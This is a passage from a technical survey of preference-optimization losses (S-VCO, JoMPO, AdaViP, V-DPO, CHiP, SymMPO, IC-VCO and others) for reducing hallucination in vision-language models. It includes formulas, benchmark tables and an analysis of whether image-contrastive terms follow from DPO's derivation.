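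The fine-tuning run used the same data as S-VCO, both images with their correct answers, but the model got slightly worse. S-VCO's result evidently depends on the comparisons and not just the data.

Removing the swap lowered performance by 2.6 points. The MMHalBench hallucination rate was 39% instead of 35%, a difference of about four answers out of 96, and MMVP accuracy was 71.7 instead of 73.0. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to shortcut learning. But the one-sided run also had half as many comparisons per pair and never used the second answer as a correct one. A cleaner test would keep one randomly chosen side of each pair. The edited image would then be the correct one half the time, and the number of comparisons would match the one-sided run.

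### Ranking several candidates at once

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, use the same three inputs as S-VCO but rank them in a single loss. For three rewards $a$, $b$ and $c$ that should come in that order, the loss is

$$\mathcal{R}(a, b, c) = -\log \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b + e^c} - \log \frac{e^b}{e^b + e^c}$$

The first part is the negative log-probability that $a$ wins among all three, and the second is the negative log-probability that $b$ beats $c$. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The second part equals $\mathcal{C}(b, c)$, which is S-VCO's reject term. The first part replaces the attend term and also compares the true image directly with the contradicting one.

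Their full objective, JoMPO, ranks the inputs for both answers and adds DPO in both directions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{JoMPO}} ={}& \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m, y_w), \hat r(m, y_l)\big) + \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m', y_l), \hat r(m', y_w)\big) \\
&+ \mathcal{R}\big(\hat r(m, y_w), \hat r(\varnothing, y_w), \hat r(m', y_w)\big) \\
&+ \mathcal{R}\big(\hat r(m', y_l), \hat r(\varnothing, y_l), \hat r(m, y_l)\big)
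\end{aligned}$$

The DPO terms need no model runs beyond S-VCO's, because all six combinations of input and answer already appear in the rankings.

For training data, Kim and Yoon searched about 17 million existing images for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically and DINOv2 does not. GPT-4o then wrote a question and two answers for each of the 5,025 pairs. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs with JoMPO, with ordinary DPO, and with DPO plus an image-preference term that uses crops. In this table, lower is better for CHAIR<sub>s</sub> and AMBER Hal, and higher is better for MMHalBench:

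| | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | AMBER Hal | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7 | 34.7 | 2.01 |
| with DPO | 28.3 | 26.8 | 2.42 |
| with DPO and crops | 26.0 | 23.0 | 2.43 |
| with JoMPO | 12.3 | 20.8 | 2.77 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0 | 31.8 | 2.48 |
| with DPO | 36.0 | 27.8 | 2.59 |
| with DPO and crops | 30.3 | 23.4 | 2.64 |
| with JoMPO | 13.0 | 24.1 | 2.88 |

JoMPO more than halved CHAIR<sub>s</sub> compared with DPO and crops on both models. It did better on MMHalBench too, but on AMBER the 13B model hallucinated slightly more often with JoMPO than with crops. JoMPO starts with two epochs of supervised training, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the other runs did, so part of its lead may come from that training.

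The contrasting images explain little of the lead. When Kim and Yoon used them in the basic one-sided loss, the MMHalBench score was 2.44, compared with 2.42 for crops, 2.39 for noise and for black images, and 2.35 for random images. Contrasting images apparently add little unless the objective also uses the answers that go with them.

Their ablation on the 7B model covers the parts of the loss:

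| | AMBER Hal | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full JoMPO | 20.8 | 2.77 |
| No swap | 21.3 | 2.55 |
| No ranking | 24.0 | 2.61 |
| No ranking, no swap | 25.5 | 2.36 |
| No ranking, no comparison of answers | 24.3 | 2.55 |
| No ranking, no no-image input | 23.7 | 2.52 |

"No ranking" must mean that separate comparisons of two images replaced the ranking, because otherwise the run that also drops the comparison of answers would have had nothing to train on. On this reading, that run's loss is close to S-VCO's, and full JoMPO does better than that run on both measures. No run drops the image comparisons entirely, so DPO on the same pairs is the nearest baseline for judging their effect.

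Swapping also helps here, at least on MMHalBench, even though neither image in a pair is an edited copy of the other, so a model has no differences between original and edited images to exploit. Some of the benefit of swapping, perhaps in S-VCO as well, must therefore come from something else, most likely the extra comparisons and the second correct answer.

On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, JoMPO lowered AMBER's Hal rate from 54.5 to 23.5, but Cover fell from 72.1 to 62.0, so the descriptions left out more of what was in the images. The MMHalBench score rose only from 3.26 to 3.43.

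Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaViP*, rank a different set of candidates. The true image with the preferred answer must beat both the true image with the rejected answer and the rejected image with the preferred answer, all in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdaViP}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r(m, y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(m, y_w)} + e^{\hat r(m, y_l)} + e^{\hat r(m', y_w)}}$$

AdaViP does not rank the two losing candidates against each other, whereas in Pesaran zadeh and colleagues' LPOI the order of all the images counts. To make the rejected image, AdaViP finds and outlines the objects in the picture, then paints each one out in a separate copy. It keeps the copy with the lowest CLIP similarity to the preferred answer, such as a park scene without its frisbee.

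The gradient pushes down the rewards of the two losing candidates in proportion to $e^{\hat r}$, so the one with the higher reward is pushed down more. Suppose the rejected image's reward is 2 below the winner's and the rejected answer's is only 0.4 below. AdaViP gives their gradients weights of 0.07 and 0.37. mDPO, which sums separate terms, would give them 0.12 and 0.40, because each term's gradient shrinks as its own margin grows. AdaViP therefore puts moderately more emphasis on the harder comparison than mDPO does. During training, the rejected images' share of the weight fell quickly and the rejected answers came to dominate, which suggests that spotting the missing object was the easier task.

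On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination fell from 52.2% to 19.9% with DPO and to 6.3% with AdaViP. (The "93.7% reduction" in the abstract is the share of responses without a hallucination. The reduction is 88%.) On the 13B model, the share was 17.7% with DPO and 4.6% with AdaViP. Lu and colleagues don't report AMBER's Cover score, so some of the drop could come from shorter or vaguer descriptions. On MMHalBench, AdaViP had a lower hallucination rate than DPO on the 7B model (28% against 42%) but a higher one on the 13B model (34% against 30%).

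Their ablation uses AMBER's yes/no questions:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| DPO | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| DPO plus an image term of equal weight | 51.8 | 72.6 |
| AdaViP | 79.9 | 85.8 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the ordinary image term did serious harm and that the joint loss made it beneficial. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the easy image comparisons crowding out the harder answer comparisons. The weights above make such a large effect surprising, and other groups have added image terms of equal weight with good results. The table also gives an F1 of 72.6 for a model with 51.8% accuracy, but at that accuracy F1 can't exceed 68.2 on the same answers. Either a figure is wrong or the two measures treat some answers differently, such as those that are neither yes nor no. The ablation is therefore weak evidence against adding the two terms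 with equal weight.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, go back a step and change the training goal from which the DPO loss follows. Alongside the usual penalty for straying from the reference model, they add a bonus for answers that depend on the image. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distributions over answers with and without the picture. In the resulting loss, the implicit reward becomes

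$$\hat r_{\text{V}}(m, y) = \beta \big[ \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) + (1 - \gamma) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m) \big]$$

with $\gamma = 1 - \alpha / \beta$. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no bonus and this is the ordinary implicit reward. Lower values replace part of the log-probability with the image by the log-probability without it, which Xie and colleagues compute by putting zeros in place of the image features.

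The implementation treats the correction for the missing image as a constant when computing gradients, so it doesn't train the model to answer without the image, as the formula seems to imply. Each pair's update has the same direction as in DPO and differs only in size. Pairs that the model would rank wrongly from the text alone get a larger update. If the image favors the preferred answer over the rejected one by 8 in log-probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.50 in DPO, 0.55 with $\gamma = 0.75$ and 0.69 with $\gamma = 0$.

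V-DPO can train on pairs of answers and pairs of images in the same dataset. For a pair of images, the text-only part is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving the image-preference term with the trained gap multiplied by $\gamma$. The gap therefore has to grow further to reach the same loss.

Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic pairs, which included both answer pairs and image pairs. In one, they replaced the cake that a couple is cutting with a pile of rocks. AMBER's Hal rate was 36.4 before training, 33.6 with the plain losses and 30.8 with V-DPO. The MMHalBench scores, in the same order, were 1.97, 2.12 and 2.36. On the human-labeled RLHF-V data, which has only answer pairs, the Hal rate was 27.3 with either method. On image pairs, V-DPO widened the gap in the answer's log-probability between the two images, as intended, by 11.01 on average, compared with 9.37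 for the plain term.

The HallusionBench results suggest that the image pairs themselves matter more than the extra weighting. The qAcc score, which requires the right answer for every version of an image, was 13.19 before training:

| Training data | Plain losses | V-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, pairs of answers only | 16.70 | 17.36 |
| Synthetic, pairs of answers and of images | 21.97 | 22.20 |

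Changing the data added about 5 points, compared with less than one from changing the objective. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image pairs, though it comes closer than any other in the paper.

V-DPO's $\gamma$ needs tuning for each dataset. Xie and colleagues chose 0.75 for the synthetic pairs and 0 for RLHF-V, and low values made results worse on the synthetic pairs. Computing the text-only probabilities with the model from before training lowered AMBER's CHAIR from 6.6 to 6.3 on the synthetic data and from 5.6 to 5.2 on RLHF-V. These probabilities don't change during training, so they can be computed once in advance.

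### Finer comparisons between answers

Improving the response-preference term can also make the image term more effective. Fu and colleagues' CHiP keeps both terms and adds two that look at parts of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The segment term is the DPO loss, except that it scores an answer by a weighted average of its token log-probabilities. Passages that differ between the two answers get more weight, so when a long description has one false clause, the update comes mostly from that clause. Fu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 1 for Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model.

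The token term measures how far the trained model's next-token distributions have moved from the reference model's along each answer. It subtracts the total for the rejected answer from the total for the preferred one, and gradients flow only through the rejected answer. Minimizing the term as printed would push the model further from its reference on rejected answers, so the sign is worth checking in the released code before reimplementing it.

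The ablation on LLaVA-1.6 separates the image term from the finer text terms. These are CHAIR<sub>s</sub> scores on Object HalBench, where lower is better:

| | Without segment and token terms | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Without image term | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| With image term | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The top left cell is ordinary DPO. The image term lowers the score by 1.3 points on its own, or about four descriptions out of 300, and by 4.3 points when combined with the finer text terms. The segment term accounts for most of this difference, since removing only that term gives a score of 8.6, while removing only the token term gives 6.1. This may be because the segment term teaches the model which words tend to be false, so less of the image comparison is wasted on the rest of the description. Fu and colleagues don't test this, and each cell is a single run.

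CHiP's gains are mostly in free descriptions. On LLaVA-1.6, AMBER's Hal rate fell from 38.9 with DPO to 24.5 with CHiP, while Cover fell from 61.0 to 57.8. On Muffin, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 13.1 to 6.2. HallusionBench scores changed much less. On LLaVA-1.6, qAcc rose from 22.2 with DPO to 23.5 with CHiP, but fAcc, the share of images with every question right, fell from 28.3 to 26.0.

### The image term on its own

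*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Image-DPO, which trains on the image comparison alone, with no response term. The model being trained chooses edits for existing photographs, image generators carry them out, and the model writes questions and answers for the new pictures. The rejected images are blurred, pixelated or further edited copies.

This makes the data easy to produce, but because the answer comes from the model itself, it may be wrong for the true image, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

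As printed, the loss compares the probability ratios $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the two images instead of their logarithms. If that is a misprint, the loss is the basic image-preference term. Otherwise, lowering the answer's probability under the rejected image reduces the loss less and less, because a ratio can't fall below zero.

Luo and colleagues tested the result on their own benchmark, ViLP, which has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the answer that the question suggests, and two contradict it. A question about a tall animal with a very long neck suggests a giraffe, for example, but one picture shows an elephant with such a neck. Each question also begins with a fact that points to the expected answer. The score is the accuracy on the 600 contradicting images:

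| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.67 |
| DPO on answers, generated images | 31.34 |
| DPO on answers, corrupted images | 31.00 |
| Image-DPO | 34.17 |

The third row shows that the corrupted images don't help simply by being in the training data, so the benefit comes from comparing images. Image-DPO's advantage over DPO on answers is 17 questions out of 600. On the 13B model, Image-DPO raised the score from 35.33 to 38.17. The gain on Cambrian-8B was larger, from 8.67 to 20.83, but it is hard to interpret because that model often didn't answer in one word as instructed.

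The image comparison alone helped less with hallucinations in free descriptions. It lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 49.1 to 45.0 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Wang and colleagues' mDPO, using all three of its terms, lowered the same model's score by 19 points. The data and evaluations differ, but the gap is consistent with the earlier finding that rejected answers teach the model something that rejected images don't.

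### The objectives side by side

The last column counts how many times the model under training must process an answer for each example:

| Objective | What varies | Data needed | What it adds to the basic image term | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | image or answer | two answers, any rejected image | response and anchor terms | 3 |
| Image-DPO | image | one answer, corrupted copies | nothing | 2 |
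| V-DPO | image or answer | pairs of images, pairs of answers, or both | text-only probability in the implicit reward | 2, plus text-only runs |
| CHiP | image or answer | two answers that differ in identifiable passages, any rejected image | response, segment and token terms | 3 |
| AdaViP | image or answer | two answers, a copy with a key object removed | one ranking over both kinds of rejected example | 3 |
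| S-VCO | image, including none | two images, each with its own answer | no-image comparison, swapped roles | 6 |
| JoMPO | image, including none, and answer | two images, each with its own answer | ranking, swapped roles, DPO in both directions | 6 |

The available data will often determine which objective to use. An ordinary preference dataset has no image for which the rejected answer is true, so S-VCO and JoMPO need edited or carefully matched images. The other objectives can use an existing dataset with a corrupted copy of each image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a third kind of pair, in which the user's instruction varies.

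Published gains are a poor guide to which objective is best, since each paper's results favor its own method and come from its own data. Deng and colleagues, who had no obvious reason to favor mDPO, compared it with S-VCO on the same edited pairs and found no clear advantage for S-VCO. It makes sense to start with mDPO as a baseline and move to a two-sided objective only if it does better on the same data.

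### The same contrast in reinforcement learning

Many newer vision-language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. A correct guess from the text alone earns the same reward as a correct answer based on the diagram, so the model can also learn to neglect the image under this kind of training.

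Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO), a method from 2025, adds a comparison between two images to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{RL}} + \kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m') \big)$$

Here $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual objective, $m'$ is a copy of the image with parts masked out, and $\kappa$ is the weight of the new term. Training maximizes the whole expression, which rewards the model when hiding parts of the image changes what it would write. V-DPO's bonus has nearly the same form, but it removes the image entirely instead of masking parts of it.

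A preference pair starts from a fixed answer that someone has judged correct for the true image. PAPO's added term instead uses solutions the model has just written. A wrong solution that depends heavily on the image raises this term as much as a correct one does, so only the checker's reward steers the model toward correct answers. PAPO therefore needs no labeled answers, but it does need problems whose results a program can check.

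The added term also has no reference model, so it rewards the size of the difference between the two distributions, whereas the image-preference loss depends on how much the gap has grown during training. Unlike $-\log \sigma$, which levels off, the divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it by writing nonsense whenever part of the image is hidden. PAPO counters this by penalizing the entropy of both distributions, which discourages the model from spreading its probability over unrelated words.

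## Does the loss still follow from DPO? The partition-function objection

Liu et al. and Deng et al. object that the image-preference term does not follow from DPO's derivation. The partition function cancels only when both sides of a comparison use the same image, but the image-preference term compares two different images. Many papers, including *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), still present the term as a plain extension of DPO.

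### The term that does not cancel

In DPO's derivation, the reward of an answer is its implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(m, x)$. Subtracting the rewards of one answer under two images gives

$$r(m, y) - r(m', y) = \hat r(m, y) - \hat r(m', y) + c, \qquad c = \beta \log \frac{Z(m, x)}{Z(m', x)}$$

If $u$ is the difference between the implicit rewards, the derivation gives the loss $-\log \sigma(u + c)$, whereas the image-preference term is $-\log \sigma(u)$.

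A small example shows the effect. Let $\beta = 1$ and suppose that only two answers exist. The first is right for the true image and the second for the other image:

| | True image | Other image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probabilities of the two answers | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Rewards | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| $Z$ | 1.86 | 1.17 |
| $\log Z$ | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Probabilities under the ideal model | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.77, 0.23 |
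| First answer's log-ratio to the reference | 0.38 | −0.16 |

The first answer's reward is 1 higher under the true image, so a Bradley-Terry judge would pick the true image 73% of the time. But the ideal model's log-ratios for that answer differ by only 0.54 between the two images, so the image-preference term gives a probability of 63%. Fitting the term to the judge's choices would widen the gap to 1 and move the model away from the ideal. Ordinary DPO doesn't have this problem, because under either image the two answers' log-ratios differ by exactly 1, the true difference in reward.

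The second answer has the opposite error. Its log-ratios differ by 1.46 between the images, while its reward, like the first answer's, differs by only 1. If an objective uses both answers and swaps the images' roles, as S-VCO does, the errors cancel in the total, although each comparison is still off by 0.46.

### What leaving it out changes

Liu and colleagues work out the consequence for training. The missing term $c$ depends on the true rewards and the reference model but not on the weights being trained, so the two losses have gradients in the same direction and differ only in size:

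$$\nabla_\theta \big[-\log \sigma(u + c)\big] = -\sigma(-u - c)\, \nabla_\theta u, \qquad \nabla_\theta \big[-\log \sigma(u)\big] = -\sigma(-u)\, \nabla_\theta u$$

For any single pair, both losses push the model to widen the gap between the images. They differ in how much weight they give each pair. In the example, $c = 0.46$, so at the start of training the pair should have a weight of 0.39, but the image-preference term gives it 0.50.

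$c$ is hard to measure, but it can be bounded, because $\beta \log Z$ always lies between the average reward of the reference model's answers and the highest reward any answer can earn. If the reference model does about equally well on both images, $c$ should be small. If the rejected image is black and has no good answer, $c$ is probably large and positive, and a loss faithful to DPO would give the pair less weight. This matches Liu and colleagues' complaint that existing methods overemphasize images that contain little information. The same reasoning suggests that omitting $c$ matters less for edited images, which usually have an answer as good as the original's.

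The objection also depends on an assumption about the labels. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(m, x)$ from every reward makes every partition function equal to 1. It doesn't change the ideal model or the ranking of answers under any one image, so we can't distinguish the adjusted rewards from the original ones by comparing answers. In the example, a judge who compared images by the adjusted rewards would pick the true image 63% of the time, as the image-preference term predicts. In practice no judge compares the images, and the true image is always labeled the winner.

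Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) take the adjusted view for text models in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They argue that the partition function should stay fixed at 1 throughout training because a language model's probabilities add up to 1.

Luo and colleagues had already addressed the leftover term in their paper on Image-DPO, which appeared before Liu and colleagues raised the objection. They keep $c$ in the loss and use the fact that $-\log \sigma$ is convex:

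$$-\log \sigma(u + c) \le -\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(2u) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(2c)$$

The last part doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the image-preference term with a doubled $\beta$ minimizes an upper bound on the loss that DPO's derivation calls for. This bound is valid, but the proposition in the paper's main text leaves out the constant, and without it the inequality can fail. For example, with $u = 3$ and $c = -3$, the left side is 0.693 and $-\log \sigma(2u)$ is 0.002. The bound can also be very loose, so it offers limited reassurance. Most steps in the paper's derivation, including the one just before the final loss, use logarithms of the probability ratios, so the missing logarithm in the printed loss is almost certainly a misprint.

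### SymMPO: comparing answers under each image

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by never comparing rewards across images. Let $y'$ be a good answer to the same question about the second image $m'$. Their pair loss asks the model to prefer $y_w$ under $m$ and $y'$ under $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m, y_w), \hat r(m, y')\big) + \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m', y'), \hat r(m', y_w)\big)$$

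Each comparison involves a single image, so its partition functions cancel. A second loss asks for the two preferences to be equally strong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big(\Delta - \Delta'\big)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of $y_w$ minus that of $y'$ under $m$, and $\Delta'$ is the log-ratio of $y'$ minus that of $y_w$ under $m'$. Liu and colleagues reason that similar images should produce similar margins. DPO's derivation doesn't imply this, but the loss has a better justification. $\Delta - \Delta'$ equals the total log-ratio of $y_w$ over both images minus the total for $y'$. The loss therefore penalizes a model that comes to favor one answer whatever the image shows, which is the shortcut that image-contrastive training is meant to prevent.

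The full objective keeps the ordinary response-preference term, which needs a rejected answer $y_l$ for the original image, and anchors the good answer for each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SymMPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + 0.5\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.0001\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The training set has 21,400 images with questions. For each image, $m'$ is its nearest neighbor by CLIP similarity. To produce the answers, Qwen2.5-VL-32B writes a detailed caption of each image, and the model to be trained answers the question several times. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then sorts the claims in these answers by whether they agree with the caption and writes one answer from the correct claims and one from the false ones.

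In one published example, the question is how the people in the photograph know each other. One image shows two men and a woman at a dinner table, and its neighbor shows two men, a woman and a child. Another example pairs a green forest with a rock outcrop with an image of an autumn forest and a fallen log. The two forest descriptions differ in almost every sentence, so not all of these pairs are hard negatives.

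Liu and colleagues trained DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same data for two epochs. These are the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the ablations at the bottom. Lower is better for CHAIR<sub>s</sub> and the hallucination rate, and higher is better for the rest:

| | HallusionBench aAcc | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
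| Before training | 41.71 | 56.5 | 2.26 | 56.2% | 71.8 |
| DPO | 40.21 | 12.9 | 2.44 | 49.0% | 71.3 |
| mDPO | 42.78 | 19.9 | 2.71 | 50.0% | 80.6 |
| SymMPO | 44.28 | 19.5 | 2.89 | 42.7% | 82.6 |
| SymMPO without pair loss | 43.22 | 18.1 | 2.53 | 50.0% | 81.7 |
| SymMPO without margin loss | 44.46 | 21.1 | 2.40 | 54.2% | 82.0 |
| SymMPO without anchor | 40.83 | 21.6 | 2.39 | 59.4% | 79.5 |

SymMPO did better than mDPO on every measure in the table. On MMHalBench, it produced about seven fewer hallucinated answers out of 96. On the 13B model, it produced four fewer, and its AMBER accuracy was 84.9, compared with 83.8 for mDPO.

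The run without the margin loss is the most useful for judging the objection. It replaces mDPO's comparison of images with comparisons of answers, which do follow from DPO, and keeps the anchor. If the missing partition functions were holding mDPO back, this run should beat it clearly. It was better by 1.7 points on HallusionBench and 1.4 on AMBER, but worse on Object HalBench and clearly worse on MMHalBench. SymMPO's advantage on those two benchmarks depends on the margin loss, which has no basis in DPO's derivation. I am surprised that a loss with such a small weight matters this much (margins of 10 and 20 would add only 0.01 to the total), so I would want the ablation repeated with other random seeds.

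### IC-VCO: putting both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues take a different route. Their method, IC-VCO, gives the model both images at once and adds an instruction to the question, either "respond based on the first image" or "respond based on the second image". Write $M$ for the two images together, $\hat x$ for the question with the instruction that points to $m$, and $y'$ again for the answer that is right for $m'$. The model's estimated probability that $y$ is the better answer is

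$$p_{\text{multi}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(M, \hat x, y) - \hat r(M, \hat x, y')\big)$$

and the loss is $-\log p_{\text{multi}}$. Both answers now share the same images and the same instruction, so the partition functions cancel, and the model still has to compare the two pictures. The order of the images is random, which keeps the model from learning that one position is usually right.

Users normally supply one image, so IC-VCO also trains on the same two answers with $m$ alone. This gives a second probability, $p_{\text{single}}$, and the loss $-\log p_{\text{single}}$. A distillation loss then uses the two-image probability as a target for the single-image one:

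$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\,p_{\text{multi}} \log p_{\text{single}} - (1 - p_{\text{multi}}) \log (1 - p_{\text{single}})$$

It applies only when $p_{\text{multi}}$ is above 0.5 and $p_{\text{single}}$ is lower than $p_{\text{multi}}$, and its gradients do not flow into $p_{\text{multi}}$. With an anchor for each setting, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IC-VCO}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \big[ 0.75\, (\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi anchor}}) + 1.75\, (\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{single anchor}}) + 0.3\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} \big]$$

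The same expression is then added with the roles of the images and answers swapped. After the swap, the two single-image losses are the same as SymMPO's pair loss, so the two repairs are more alike than their descriptions suggest.

The distillation loss and the single-image loss both push the single-image margin up, but the distillation loss is much weaker. If $p_{\text{multi}} = 0.8$ and $p_{\text{single}} = 0.6$, the distillation gradient has magnitude $0.3 \times (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.06$, and the single-image gradient has magnitude $1.75 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.70$. Removing the distillation lowered the average over five benchmarks from 63.35 to 63.04. Removing single-image training altogether lowered it only to 62.69, so most of what the model learns from pairs of images carries over to single images. By comparison, changing the 0.5 threshold to 0.6 or 0.7 moved the average by up to 0.23 points.

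Deng and colleagues trained IC-VCO and its rivals on two 7-billion-parameter models, once with generated images and once with edited ones. Before preference training, they fine-tuned every model for one epoch on the correct answers. IC-VCO had the highest average in all four settings. With edited images, this is how it compares with the best rival on each model:

| | Interleave, SymMPO | Interleave, IC-VCO | OneVision, S-VCO | OneVision, IC-VCO |
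|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 40.66 | 43.31 | 45.69 | 44.67 |
| AMBER | 82.60 | 81.81 | 86.94 | 86.36 |
| CRPE (objects and relations) | 79.03 | 79.52 | 83.76 | 84.66 |
| R-Bench (corrupted images) | 63.10 | 62.69 | 67.00 | 69.38 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 45.19 | 49.44 | 48.31 | 49.01 |
| Average | 62.11 | 63.35 | 66.34 | 66.82 |

On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, about two thirds of IC-VCO's lead comes from BLINK. Several of BLINK's 14 tasks use more than one image, and IC-VCO is the only method here that trained on several images at once, so the gain may come more from practice with multi-image inputs than from a sounder loss. On LLaVA-OneVision, the lead comes mainly from R-Bench, where IC-VCO stayed near the untrained model's 69.06 and S-VCO fell below it. S-VCO did slightly better than IC-VCO on both HallusionBench and AMBER, even though it compares rewards across images, which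 is the flaw IC-VCO repairs.

### Does the mismatch do measurable harm?

Deng and colleagues tested the objection by training with the bare image-preference term and with ordinary DPO. The image term scored 1.97 points lower than DPO on generated images and 0.56 points lower on edited ones. They also reintroduced a mismatch into the two-image setting by comparing the same answer under the two instructions, which lowered the score by a smaller amount.

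The pattern fits the theory, since the harm is largest when the two inputs differ most, which is also when $c$ is likely to be large. But the test changes the training task as well as the partition functions. DPO trains the model to choose between answers to a given image, which is what the benchmarks require, while the bare image term trains it to choose between images for a given answer. Liu and colleagues raise this as a separate objection, which they call indirect supervision. Either problem could explain the lower scores, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

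Luo and colleagues found the opposite order. On their benchmark of misleading questions, the image term alone beat DPO on answers by about 3 points. Their model wrote and judged its own answers, so its answer pairs may have been poor. In Deng and colleagues' data, each answer is right for one image and wrong for the other, so comparing the answers is much more informative.

The same tables suggest that the image term does no harm as part of a larger loss. mDPO beat DPO in all four settings, by 0.16 to 1.62 points. But mDPO also has an anchor, and removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered its score by 2.20 points, more than mDPO's lead over DPO in any setting. No run adds only an anchor to DPO. The closest is SymMPO, which Deng and colleagues ran without its response-preference term, leaving the comparison of answers under each image, the anchor and the lightly weighted margin loss. mDPO and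 SymMPO scored within 0.2 points of each other in every setting, and each was ahead in two. The anchor therefore probably explains most of mDPO's lead over DPO, and the image term had little effect either way.

Only Wang and colleagues separate the two parts fully. On Bunny-v1.0-3B, the MMHalBench results were:

| | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| with anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
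| with image term | 2.50 | 48% |
| with both | 2.96 | 42% |

The image term helped even without the anchor, and it helped more than the anchor did, as on Object HalBench. The rejected images were crops, and the answer pairs came from an ordinary preference dataset in which neither answer was written for a second image. Deng and colleagues' pairs already train the model to change its answer when the image changes, so an image term has less to add.

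In Liu and colleagues' study, DPO had a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 12.9 on Object HalBench with the 7B model, far better than mDPO's 19.9 and SymMPO's 19.5. With the 13B model, the figures were 15.4, 20.9 and 20.4. But Wang and colleagues had found mDPO well ahead of DPO on this benchmark, and another group had found the same in its reruns. The missing partition functions can't be the reason for mDPO's poor score in Liu and colleagues' study, since SymMPO did about as badly.

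Liu and colleagues blame their captions, which focus on objects and the general scene and leave the answers unreliable about fine details. But DPO learned from answers produced in the same way. DPO may instead have made the model mention fewer objects, which lowers CHAIR<sub>s</sub> even if the model uses the image no better. DPO's drop on HallusionBench, from 41.71 to 40.21, is consistent with this, but the paper doesn't report how many of each image's objects the descriptions mentioned.

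### The anchor has the same flaw

Both repairs keep an anchor term, which doesn't follow from DPO's derivation either. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that the partition function cancels only when a loss subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. With a single answer, the partition function remains, and the model has to learn it separately. The anchor compares one answer's implicit reward with a fixed number, so it leaves out a partition function just as the image-preference term does. Yet both repairs did clearly worse without the anchor.

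Following the derivation exactly doesn't guarantee good behavior, either. Im and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contains only a preference for B over A. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it would fall even if A dropped to 0.2 and B to 0.25. C would then rise to 0.55, although nobody had judged it. Because the partition function cancels, nothing in the loss discourages this.

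Their remedy is a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two answers near its original level, after adjusting for length. Unlike mDPO's anchor, it doesn't always push the preferred answer's probability up. They tested it only on text, where it improved the balance between answer quality and general ability. It would be natural to try it in place of the anchor.

### Contrastive learning as a justification

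The image-preference term can also be justified without DPO. Suppose a model sees an answer and two images and has to say which image the answer describes. If both images are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the true image a probability of

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m')} = \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m')\big)$$

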